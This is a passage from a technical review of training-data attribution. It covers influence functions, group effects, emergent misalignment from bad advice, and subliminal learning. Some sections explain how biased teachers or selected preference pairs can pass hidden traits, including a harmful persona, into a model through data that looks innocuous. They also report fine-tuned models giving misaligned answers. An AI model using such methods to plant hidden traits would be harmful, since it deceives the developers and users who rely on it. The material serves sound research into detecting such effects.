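The matched controls largely answer the objection that people can stretch partial relevance to cover anything. The structural conditions came from filters that other researchers had designed for an earlier study, so nobody invented them to fit the top sentences. Random sentences met the same conditions much less often. Retraining then showed that the influential sentences affected the model more than the random ones did, a result that doesn't depend on a reader's judgement of relevance.

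The controls don't show that the sentences matter because of their shared structure. To test that, researchers could remove sentences that have the structure but low influence scores, and compare the damage with that from removing influential sentences that lack the structure.

Some sentences counted as indirect evidence would ordinarily count as direct evidence. For example, the filter for agreement between determiners and nouns missed "those products" in "It is not positioned to compete with those products" because "products" was not on its list of nouns. Three of the 15 filters used word lists by design. The researchers did not check a sample of the influential sentences by hand, so nobody knows how much other direct evidence the filters missed.

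Yao and colleagues dealt with this problem by estimating how many sentences their filter had missed. They read 4,000 sentences that had passed the filter and found one that it should have caught, which suggested about 2,250 in their 9 million remaining sentences. They then added 2,250 sentences with the opposite word order to cancel these out. An estimate from a single missed sentence is very rough, but it gives readers some idea of how many the filter missed.

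Retraining is also necessary because a sentence that looks relevant can have the opposite effect from what a person would expect. Oba and colleagues wanted to teach their models that an invented verb takes an object, as in "some trees wugged the car". Some of their training sentences had the form "every lion hunts what no prey can wug". A linguist would see that "what" is the object of "wug" and count the sentence as evidence that the verb needs one. But the more of these sentences the models were trained on, the more they preferred "some trees wugged", with no object, apparently because they had learned that nothing comes after "wug".

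## Can examples that look alike act differently, and unlike ones act alike?

Reading the top examples explains a behaviour only if a text's visible content is closely related to its effect in training. However, examples of the same kind may contribute very different amounts, and examples with nothing visible in common may affect a model in similar ways. Researchers have produced both results, though mostly with data they built or selected for the purpose.

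### Bad advice with unequal effects

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on wrong advice about a single subject can have the same effect, but harmless versions of the same data don't. One explanation is that the model already has something like a villain's persona from its earlier training, and strengthening this persona helps it predict harmful answers.

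Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether all the harmful examples are equally responsible. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and did the same with bad advice about cars and about education. They then asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, ten times each, ranging from what it would do as ruler of the world to how to put out a pan of burning oil. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 9 for how well it fitted human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. The original model almost never gave misaligned answers.

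Paulo and colleagues computed influence scores from the fine-tuned model's own answers, weighting each answer's gradient by how far the answer's score was from the average for that question. Good and bad answers therefore counted in opposite directions, which cancels what they have in common, such as being advice or in English. They then removed a fifth of the career advice and retrained the model 12 times for each way of choosing that fifth, using four random initialisations and three orderings of the data.

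| Removed from the training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 45% |
| Random 20% | almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful by WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% rated least harmful by WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. It marked all the bad advice as unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by its confidence.

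The differences are modest but probably not due to chance in the sampled answers. With 440 answers per model, a rate of 45% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and averaging over 12 models reduces that to about 0.7. These standard errors don't include the effect of other differences between training runs.

Training on small subsets produced much larger differences. With 5% of the data (about 295 examples), the misalignment rate reached 60% for one selection but only 20% for another. A random 5% was enough to match the full dataset's rate. With 1% of the examples, repeated so that the model trained for as long as before, the most influential examples restored most of the misalignment, while the least influential caused almost none.

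These tests compare only the two ends of the ranking, so the examples in between might still all be equivalent. Paulo and colleagues therefore sorted the data by influence, cut it into ten equal bins and trained separate models on each bin. Training on the top bin gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth of the data, and training on the bottom bin gave a rate about 20 points lower. The rate tended to fall across the whole ranking, though not at every step from one bin to the next.

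Training on the least influential advice alone still makes a model somewhat misaligned, but training on the other examples instead makes it more misaligned. Part of the difference may be how well each subset teaches the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad advice on the original subject just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

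In a further experiment, Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice and measured how well each ranking separated the two. The AUC, which is the chance that a random piece of bad advice ranks above a random piece of good advice, was 0.9998 for WildGuard and 0.9171 for influence scores computed with EK-FAC. Yet removing the 20% that EK-FAC ranked highest left the models slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's top 20%, which contained more bad advice. Separating harmful from harmless data, as Kowal and colleagues do with concept directions, is therefore a different task from finding the harmful data that contributes most to misalignment.

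### What marks the influential advice?

All of this advice belongs to one easily named group, but that doesn't explain why some of it matters more, though a narrower group might. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples on five traits: how wrong the advice was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user was, how subtle the error was and how confident the answer sounded. Influential advice tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings also changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. The length of an example and the model's loss on it predicted very little.

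The paper prints ten of the most influential pieces of career advice and the ten least influential, and some of them answer nearly the same question:

| Question | Advice among the most influential | Advice among the least influential |
|---|---|---|
| How to explain a three-year career gap | Claim to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency | Say that technology was changing too quickly |
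| Which projects would show DevOps skills (running and updating software systems) | Build complex websites with HTML and CSS | Copy code files by hand with outdated tools |

Most readers would probably call the influential advice absurd and the other advice merely poor, which fits the ratings for wrongness. But a reader who saw only the ten most influential answers could easily conclude that their theme is "discourages education", because four of them tell the user not to bother with courses or certificates. It would then be hard to explain why two of the ten least influential answers give similar advice.

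Paulo and colleagues conclude that they can't convincingly explain what makes an example influential. The cause could be a trait they didn't rate or a combination of those they did. Influence also depends on the model, so the cause may be something no one would call a trait of the advice.

### Different models, different top examples

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. In every one, removing the most influential fifth of the examples led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth, so unequal influence is not limited to OLMo.

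However, the models differed in how they ranked examples by influence. For the advice about cars, most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, and for careers and education, some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training explains only part of the difference.

Errors in the scores could still explain low correlations, so the researchers also tested the rankings by retraining OLMo on data filtered with other models' scores. These scores usually worked to some extent, but the difference in effect between removing the most and the least influential examples was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. The same was true when they retrained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Scores from a model of the same family didn't clearly work better than scores from another family.

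We should expect some disagreement, because the gradient depends on how a model represents a text and how badly it predicts that text, and models differ in both. Koh and Liang's two fish classifiers had different top photographs, but that was less surprising because the classifiers differed far more than these language models, which are all of the same general type and learn the same bad behaviour from the same data.

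### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Examples with no visible connection can also have a common effect. The clearest case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They gave a language model, the teacher, an instruction that it loves owls, and had it continue short lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction. After fine-tuning, the student answered "owl" more often when asked for its favourite animal.

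*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) includes some of these lists. In one, a teacher instructed to love owls received the numbers 817, 53, 29, 751 and 372, repeated them, and added 43, 19, 582, 291 and 857. These numbers have no apparent connection to owls. Cloud and colleagues also failed to find the trait by having language models judge the lists, or by giving a model hundreds or thousands of them to read at once.

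On average, though, the lists are slightly more probable for a model with the owl instruction than for one without it. One early theory was that certain numbers are tied to certain animals, so that raising the probability of "087" also raises that of "owl". But the effect persisted when Schrodi and colleagues left such numbers out. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises their work as showing that most of the transfer depends on rare positions in the lists where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Hiding these positions during training mostly removes the effect. A program can therefore find the part of the data that matters, but only by comparing models, and a person couldn't recognise it in a new list.

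Hadley and Gultepe asked whether the link between owls and numbers has any meaning. A teacher model that likes cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives, or the link might be an accident of the model's weights. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student, reasoning that noise should drown out a meaningful link but strengthen an accidental one. They used 30,000 replies per animal and repeated the noisy version with ten random seeds. With the noise, the shift in animal preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

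This supports the idea of an accidental link but doesn't prove it. Noise might also make a model easier to change in any direction. Hadley and Gultepe tried only one version of the test, with about eight animals, and acknowledge that noise may not be the main cause in ordinary models. An accidental link would explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, and why shuffling the numbers destroys it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) is harder to explain this way, because it found that students often pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own. But the student might first learn the teacher's trait from meaningless marks in the data, then favour related answers because its own concepts overlap.

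### What the student learns

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how meaningless data can teach a meaningful trait. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like such a vector. It makes the model favour the animal and, as a side effect, slightly changes the numbers the model writes. A student model trained to imitate these numbers learns a similar vector, and so also comes to favour the animal.

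Undoing the change along the student's learned direction removed more than half of the behaviour. In a comparison of 16 animals, the vector failed to produce a preference for four of them in the original Qwen model, and preferences for those four were not learned from number lists either.

Hadley and Gultepe got a different result. When they biased the teacher with a steering vector, the student copied the vector at the same layer where they had applied it. When they used a written instruction instead, the student learned the preference but showed no such vector. The two teams measured different things, which may explain part of the conflict. Blank and colleagues compared activations with and without the instruction, while Hadley and Gultepe used activations from requests to talk about an animal. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a vector directly on lists from instructed teachers,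 and the preference didn't transfer.

Both teams looked for the hidden signal in gradients, which influence functions also use. Blank and colleagues found a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector when they averaged over 1,024 prompts. Hadley and Gultepe found a similar component for teachers biased with vectors, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama, but not for instructed teachers. They found nothing relevant in the original model's activations for either kind of teacher.

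An influence ranking might therefore identify number lists as causes of an answer about owls, and a person reading the lists would probably think the ranking was wrong. But these measurements average over many lists, so they don't show that an influence function could find the ones that matter most. The signal in each list may be too weak for that.

### Is it an artifact of the training method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile and comes from LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each table of weights. Each correction is the product of two thin tables, whose width is called its rank. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

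Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists per dataset, usually with six datasets for each condition. They then asked 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each. These are the percentages of answers that named the teacher's animal:

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
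| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 29.3 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 2.1 |

The effect generally rose and then fell as the rank increased, and it disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. At rank 8, the student trained on the cat lists named cats in 39.0% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 1.0% when the prompt called the model ChatGPT. With the ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing, the student trained on the wolf lists named wolves in 97.9% of answers, far more than before, while the cat lists had almost no effect.

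In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues rejected the claim that the effect rises and then falls with rank. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, the size of the training steps, for all ranks, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, the student named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time when all the weights were trainable.

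Low rank is one form of regularization, meaning anything that limits how freely a model can fit its training data. Feng and colleagues found that other forms had the same effect. Penalising large changes to the weights restored the preference at rank 256, where it had almost vanished. Adding more distinct lists also strengthened it, though training all the weights took orders of magnitude more lists than training at rank 2. The effect doesn't depend on LoRA alone, so "LoRA artifact" is probably too narrow a description. Nief and colleagues' broader point that the training set-up matters a great deal still holds up well.

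Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 8B students named the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time after training on lists from an instructed teacher, while Nief and colleagues found almost no effect in the same model. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many lists, which may explain some of the difference. Blank and colleagues concluded that the effect needs an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter, but Nief's and Feng's teams found that it also occurs with plain gradient descent.

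### Ordinary data with a hidden effect

Number lists from a biased teacher are unusual training data, but Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that existing data can have a similar effect. They only selected pairs from an ordinary preference dataset, in which each prompt has a preferred response and a rejected one.

Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes of the same title, explain the selection. Take a system prompt s that describes the trait, such as a love of owls. For a prompt p with preferred response r⁺ and rejected response r⁻, the score is:

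w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

P is the probability a model assigns to a response. The first bracket is the model's preference for r⁺ with the instruction, and the second is the same preference without it. Suppose a model assigns the preferred response to a cooking question 2 times the probability of the rejected one without the owl instruction, and 2.2 times with it. Then w is log 2.2 − log 2, or about 0.1. A reader would see two recipes, one slightly better than the other.

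The researchers discard pairs directly related to the trait, keep those with the highest scores, and train a model to favour the preferred responses. In the theory behind this, the effect of an instruction is a direction and each pair is an arrow. Many pairs that each point very slightly along the owl direction can together move the model along it, even if they have no topic in common. Syla and Li describe experiments on animal preferences, a harmful persona, and always replying in another language after training only on English text.

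This result matters more for attribution than the number lists do, because every selected pair could have been in the dataset already. But the researchers chose the pairs for their shared effect, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary dataset happens to lean strongly towards an unrelated trait.

People can sometimes find signs of a behaviour in training data that seems unrelated to it. In phantom transfer, the teacher model answers ordinary instructions instead of listing numbers, and a filter removes references to the target of its preference. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often still identify the preference by reading what remains. In such cases, people might be able to name what the top examples have in common if they knew to look for a faint pattern.

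### Image features that people can't see

Image research had already shown in 2019 that models can learn from patterns people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built a training set in which every picture appeared to have the wrong label:

1. Take a picture, say of a dog, and choose another class as its new label, say "cat".
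2. Change the pixels slightly, until an existing classifier sees a cat. To a person it still looks like the same dog.
3. Do this for the whole dataset and train a new classifier on the altered pictures with their new labels.
4. Test the new classifier on normal pictures with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a classifier trained on normal data was right 95.3% of the time, and one trained on altered pictures with randomly chosen new labels was right 63.3% of the time. A harder version gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so every picture labelled "cat" might look like a dog. A classifier that relied on what people see would then call real dogs cats. The one trained on these pictures was still right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

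The pictures labelled "cat" therefore taught the classifier to recognise real cats, through patterns that no one could see. Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary photographs contain these patterns too, and that classifiers use them because they predict the label well. If so, someone who describes a group of the most influential photographs as "cats with pointed ears" may be naming a visible feature that accompanies the one the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as models rely on such patterns.

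Unlike the hidden patterns in number lists, these patterns were not specific to the classifier that produced them. Several other types of network trained on the altered pictures also learned to classify normal ones, so the patterns belong partly to the data. But *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes a second kind of misleading picture, in which the alterations don't use predictive patterns and only exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

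### How common are these cases?

Nobody has measured how often either case occurs in the data that companies use to train large models. Paulo and colleagues found unequal effects among similar examples in three datasets and in all eleven models they tested, but those datasets are small and contain only bad advice. Relevant and irrelevant texts differ much more in a pretraining corpus, so visible content may predict influence better there.

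The evidence mainly shows that it's possible for unlike examples to have a common effect. In most of the language experiments, researchers biased a teacher model or selected the data to produce the effect, and its strength varied enormously with the training set-up. These conditions are plausible, because developers often train models on text written by other models and often fine-tune with LoRA. Image classifiers offer better evidence that patterns people can't see matter in natural data, but it isn't clear how far this applies to text.

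The dependence on the model is easier to act on, because it changes how widely a name for the top examples applies. If the engineer found that absurd posts contributed most to the advice about salt, that would be a finding about one model, trained in one way on those posts. If she moved to a new base model, a filter for absurd posts might still help, as scores borrowed from other models partly did for OLMo, but the posts that mattered most could be different. She would need to compute the scores again before relying on the old name. If two models gave her different top examples, that alone wouldn't mean either list was wrong.

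## Is a behaviour owed to a small group, and do its members' effects add up?

A small group of training examples may be necessary for a behaviour, meaning that a model trained without the group loses the behaviour, or sufficient, meaning that the group alone would teach it. An engineer who filters out sarcastic posts to remove a behaviour will succeed only if those posts are necessary for it. In the bad-advice experiments, a random 5% of the data was sufficient for the full effect, but a random 20% could be removed without reducing it.

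Influence scores alone don't show whether a behaviour depends on the group of examples an engineer has found. Grosse and colleagues found that a small part of the data holds much of the total influence, but a model trained without that part might still learn the behaviour from the rest.

### Removing the top 10,000 images

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, tested whether image classifiers need particular photographs to learn a concept. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a tenth of ImageNet, or about 128,000 photographs. One concept was snakes. The other was a change from fine detail to a smooth area, such as fur against a plain background. The experiment had three steps:

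1. Train a probe, a simple linear classifier that uses the activations in one layer of the network to tell images with the concept from images without it. If the probe is accurate, count the concept as present in that layer.
2. Use TRAK to score every training photograph by its contribution to the probe's answers, averaged over many test images and 20 networks.
3. Remove the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring photographs, retrain the networks and train new probes on them.

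The new probes were as accurate as the old ones for both concepts, even without the top 10,000 photographs. The same was true of sparse probes, which could use only a few of the layer's activations, although Konz and colleagues had thought that removing photographs might reduce their accuracy more. They conclude that support for a concept is spread widely over the training images. This fits the scores, which were about the same for most photographs.

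The networks didn't need the top images, but these were alike enough that a person could easily have named the group. For the snake concept, they were whole snakes in the deeper layers and snake-like textures in an earlier one. With sparse probes, nearly all the highest- and lowest-scoring images had a honeycomb texture like snake scales.

The experiment leaves other explanations open because the researchers kept the probes' own training images unchanged, including all of the roughly 2,200 snake photographs in the original training set. A retrained network might have learned its features from lizards and ropes, and the new probe could then have used those features to pick out snakes. The removal test also covered only the layer where the concepts were clearest, so it is weak evidence for the paper's claim that a concept's location in the network stayed the same. The test set for the second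 concept had only 20 images, so each image counted for five percentage points.

The result also depends on how well TRAK ranked the photographs. If it ranked them badly, removing its top 10,000 might have changed nothing even if a different small group was essential. And broad concepts such as "snake" are the ones we would most expect to depend on many examples. A single odd answer could still depend on very few, as one prediction did on the four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data.

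### Why single scores can mislead about groups

Suppose two forum posts, A and B, are near-duplicates that recommend salt for burns, and a model gives this advice if it has trained on at least one of them. Removing A alone changes nothing, because B is still there. Now suppose instead that the model gives the advice only if it has trained on both, perhaps because one mentions salt and the other burns. Removing either post then ends the behaviour. If 1 stands for losing the behaviour completely, the effects are:

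| What the behaviour needs | Remove A | Remove B | Sum of the two | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either post | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both posts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first case, neither post would appear among the top examples, although together they account for the whole behaviour. In the second, the scores add up to twice the true effect. So the most important pair may not include the most important single examples, and no ranking of single examples can show which case applies.

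Influence functions can make the same mistake, because a model that has fitted both near-duplicates well has almost no gradient on either.

### Adding up influence scores

The standard influence estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores. This is correct for a tiny change in the examples' weights, because the effects of such small changes are approximately linear and therefore add up. Removing a whole group is a much larger change, so the sum may not predict its effect accurately.

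In the earlier example with the numbers 2, 4 and 9, adding up the individual effects underestimates the effect of removing 2 and 4 together. Removing both raises the mean from 5 to 9, a change of 4, but the influence estimates for the two numbers add up to only 1.33. Even the true effects of removing each number alone add up to only 2. Removing 4 from the full set raises the mean by 0.5, but removing it after 2 has gone raises the mean by 2.5, because 4 is then half of the remaining data.

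In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that the sums often work better than this example suggests. They built 1,700 groups from each of five datasets, with between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples in each group. Some groups had similar features or similar gradients, and others had high influence on one test example. The researchers then retrained a logistic regression repeatedly, leaving out one group each time.

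The estimated effects were often far from the actual ones, and usually too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. This may be partly because the groups varied a hundredfold in size, and larger groups tend to have larger effects.

The method also worked fairly well for groups that arose naturally. Koh and colleagues grouped the examples in a dataset of sentence pairs by the crowdworker who wrote them, and the rank correlations were 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a crowdworker wrote did not predict that person's influence.

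However, Koh and colleagues couldn't fully explain why the sum ranked groups so well. They constructed artificial data on which the sum had the opposite sign from a more accurate estimate, and other data on which it ranked groups poorly even when each group consisted of copies of one example. They tested only logistic regression and its multi-class version, and left open whether neural networks would behave the same way.

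### The most influential group

Ranking many groups roughly correctly is easier than finding the one group that matters most. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied the harder problem of finding the k examples whose joint removal changes a behaviour the most. They proved that the usual shortcut, taking the k highest-scoring examples, can fail even in linear regression, and even when each score is the exact effect of removing that example alone.

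One reason is what they call amplification. Suppose a training set contains c identical copies of an example, each with leverage h (roughly its share of the total curvature). Removing all the copies has this many times the effect of removing one:

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

Removing c copies always has more than c times the effect of removing one. With a leverage of 0.2, removing two copies has 2.7 times the effect of removing one, and removing four has 16 times the effect. Any copies that remain keep the prediction from changing much, but once they are all gone, little else in the data does. This is a milder version of the case in which either post is enough.

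Suppose an engineer may remove two examples and has two pairs of identical copies to choose from:

| Pair | Leverage of each copy | Effect of removing one | Sum for the pair | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Second | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

She would take the first pair because its members score higher, but removing the second pair would change the behaviour almost twice as much.

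The opposite problem is that members' effects can cancel. In one of Hu and colleagues' regression examples, removing the two data points with the largest individual effects in the wanted direction changed the prediction less than removing just one of them. Once that point was gone, removing the other moved the prediction back.

A slower method avoids some of these mistakes by removing the top example, retraining the model, scoring the remaining examples again, and repeating. Hu and colleagues tested it on predicting the strength of concrete, classifying waveforms and recognising handwritten digits. At every group size they tried, the groups it found were on average more influential than those found by the one-pass ranking. But it would still fail on the table above, because it would begin with the first pair and could not undo that choice. It also requires retraining the model for every example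 removed, which is impractical for a large language model.

Hu and colleagues also question how researchers compare attribution methods. A popular measure, the linear datamodeling score, adds up a method's scores over subsets of the training data and checks how well the sums predict the outputs of models trained on those subsets. A method may therefore do well because it fits the assumption that effects add up.

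The datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues are linear formulas that predicted model outputs almost perfectly. This does not settle the worry, because the tests used random halves of the training data, which rarely reveal redundancy. If either of two near-duplicates is enough for a behaviour, a linear formula fitted to random halves gives each a weight of 0.5, and the sum of 1 is the correct effect of removing both. If any one of ten near-duplicates is enough, each gets a weight of about 0.002. The sum is then about 0.02, although removing all ten would end the behaviour. Only one random half in 1,024 leaves out all ten, so the formula can predict the output well for nearly every random half and still underestimate the group's effect.

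### A correction for pairs

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples in a group. Let dᵢ be the estimated shift in the parameters from removing example i. If the behaviour measure is the loss on the query, the estimated effect of removing the group is:

sum of the single estimates + ½ Σᵢⱼ dᵢᵀ H_query dⱼ

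H_query is the curvature of the query's loss, and the sum runs over all pairs, including each example with itself. A pair's term is positive if the two examples shift the parameters in ways that affect the query similarly, and negative if their effects on it are opposed. The same formula applies to adding examples, with the shifts reversed.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, currently at 1, and the loss on the query is ½(θ − 3)², which is 2. Adding either of two near-duplicate training examples would move the parameter up by 1. The slope of the loss is −2, so the standard estimate is that each would lower the loss by 2 and both together by 4, which is impossible because the loss can't fall below zero. The curvature is 1, so the new terms add ½(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, and the corrected estimate for the pair is a fall of 2. This is exact, because the pair moves the parameter to 3,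 where the loss is zero. If they are added in turn, the first example lowers the loss by 1.5 and the second by 0.5.

For a logistic regression with two classes, the term for a pair is the product of the model's errors on the two examples and the similarity of their features. Nearly the same two factors determine whether a training example resembles a query. Two similar examples are partly redundant if they have the same label, but they help more together than separately if their labels differ, because together they help locate the boundary between the classes.

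Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining from scratch for six combinations of model and dataset, up to a ResNet-9 image classifier. They deliberately built groups of similar examples, for which sums of scores tend to do badly. The rank correlation between the ordinary sum and the actual effects ranged from strong to almost zero. Adding the pairwise term raised the correlation in every case, by as much as 0.67.

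The more alike the top examples are, the more their effects overlap and the less reliable the sum of their scores becomes. This complicates the idea that top examples form a tight group.

Choosing training data by influence shows the practical cost. Heo and colleagues picked 13,534 examples (5%) from a pool of about 270,000 and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them, with a separate selection for each of seven tasks. These are the average results over the seven tasks and the accuracy on grade-school mathematics:

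| How they chose the examples | Average over seven tasks | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.00 | 46.75 |
| Highest influence scores | 57.31 | 19.35 |
| Highest gradient cosines | 61.17 | 41.83 |
| Influence with the pairwise term | 66.85 | 52.69 |

The examples with the highest influence scores were worse training data than random ones. Redundancy is a likely reason, because in smaller experiments on images the highest-scoring examples came from only a few classes. But some of the improvement may come from avoiding outliers, because the pairwise term also penalises any single example that would shift the model a lot, and the Llama comparison doesn't separate this from the penalty for redundancy.

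The correction accounts for the curvature of the query's loss, but it still adds up the parameter shifts as if each example acted alone. In Hu and colleagues' regression examples, the behaviour measure is linear in the parameters, so H_query is zero. The correction is then also zero and would not help the engineer choose between the two pairs of copies.

### What a sum can hide

A group's total can also be misleading because positive and negative scores can cancel out. Suppose four sarcastic posts have influence scores of 5, 4, −4 and −5 for the salt advice, and four other posts all score 0. Both groups total 0, but two posts in the first group promote the advice and two suppress it.

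Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, describe exactly what the total leaves out:

1. For each member of a group, estimate where the model's parameters would move if every example in the group had that member's gradient. A group of 100 examples gives 100 points.
2. Average the points. This centre is the same as the standard group estimate, which adds up the shifts from the individual members.
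3. Measure how far the points lie from the centre. For a particular behaviour, Choi and colleagues use half the variance of the members' influence scores.

For scores of 5, 4, −4 and −5, the mean is 0 and the average squared distance from it is (25 + 16 + 16 + 25)/4 = 20.5, so the spread is 10.25. For four scores of 0, the spread is 0. An engineer who saw only the totals would expect no change from deleting either group. From the spread, she can see that deleting part of the first group could have a large effect, and that "sarcastic" may be the wrong way to divide the posts.

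The researchers then asked whether a larger spread goes with a larger error in the group estimate. They used three image classifiers, including a logistic regression and a ResNet-9, and drew 100 random groups of each size. They measured the error against the proximal Bregman response function rather than against retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions actually estimate this function.

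For groups of 1% of the training data, the typical rank correlation between spread and squared error was 0.87 for the logistic regression, 0.70 for a small network and 0.53 for the ResNet-9. For groups of 50%, it was 0.12 to 0.15. Spread is therefore a useful warning sign for small random groups but of little use for large ones.

Choi and colleagues also split each group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients. One random group of 6,000 handwritten digits split into clusters of 5,997 and 3, with opposite effects on several types of digit. Across 100 such groups, leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution reduced the share of variation that the estimates explained (R²) from 0.995 to 0.636. A few examples can therefore strongly influence the total effect of a large, unremarkable group.

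Giving each cluster its own weight, adjusted for the curvature that the removed examples would take with them, made the estimates more accurate:

| Model and share removed | Standard sum, R² | One adjusted weight | Two adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Small network, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet-9, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 |

In the two neural networks, most of the improvement came from rescaling the whole group's estimate, and splitting the group added little.

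All of these groups were random, but people who read top examples are interested in groups chosen for high scores or a common theme, which could behave very differently. A low spread doesn't guarantee that the effects of similar examples add up. Ten identical copies have a spread of zero, yet amplification can make the sum of their scores far smaller than their combined effect.

### Looking alike and mattering as a group

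If members' effects don't add up, the surest way to measure a group's effect is to remove the whole group and retrain. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) did this in *GUDA* for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They wanted to know which group of training images contributed most to a generated image, and whether a method that needs less compute than retraining could find it.

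They first trained one model on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as horses and cars, and ten more models that each left out one class. For each of 2,048 generated images, they took the most important class to be the one whose removal most reduced a lower bound on the image's log-probability. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 artistic styles and measured how leaving out each of 16 styles affected 320 images.

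GUDA replaces the retraining with unlearning. It takes the finished model and fine-tunes it to act as if it had never seen the group, while keeping its behaviour on the other groups. For CIFAR-10, this took about 2 hours in total, compared with 208 for retraining. The table shows how often each method picked the same top group as retraining did:

| Method | CIFAR-10 classes | Artistic styles |
|---|---|---|
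| Guessing | 10% | 6% |
| Visual similarity | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| Single-image scores, averaged by class (DAS) | 71.6% | not tested |
| Single-image scores, summed by class (D-TRAK) | 60.9% | not tested |
| GUDA | 72.7% | 45.6% |

Visual similarity here means how close the generated image is to each group's training images in CLIP, a model that represents images by their content. It did much better than guessing, so looking alike is evidence of contribution. But for a third of the CIFAR-10 images and two thirds of the artistic ones, the most similar group was not the one whose removal mattered most.

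Murata and colleagues argue that directly measuring the effect of removing a group works better than combining scores for single images. The CIFAR-10 results only partly support this, because averaging the scores from DAS, an attribution method for diffusion models, did almost as well as GUDA. DAS was a worse guide to which class mattered when each class was ranked by its single highest-scoring image instead of its average, and its agreement fell from 71.6% to 62.5%.

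None of the methods could be expected to reach 100% agreement with retraining, because the retraining results are uncertain. When the researchers replaced the lower bound with a direct estimate of log-probability, the retrained models gave the same top class for only 68% of the images. Images also need to be assigned to the correct groups. When the researchers moved 5% of the images in each CIFAR-10 class into other classes and retrained on the altered groups, the methods' agreement with retraining fell by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points.

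## Does attributing to a concept instead of an output give clearer groups?

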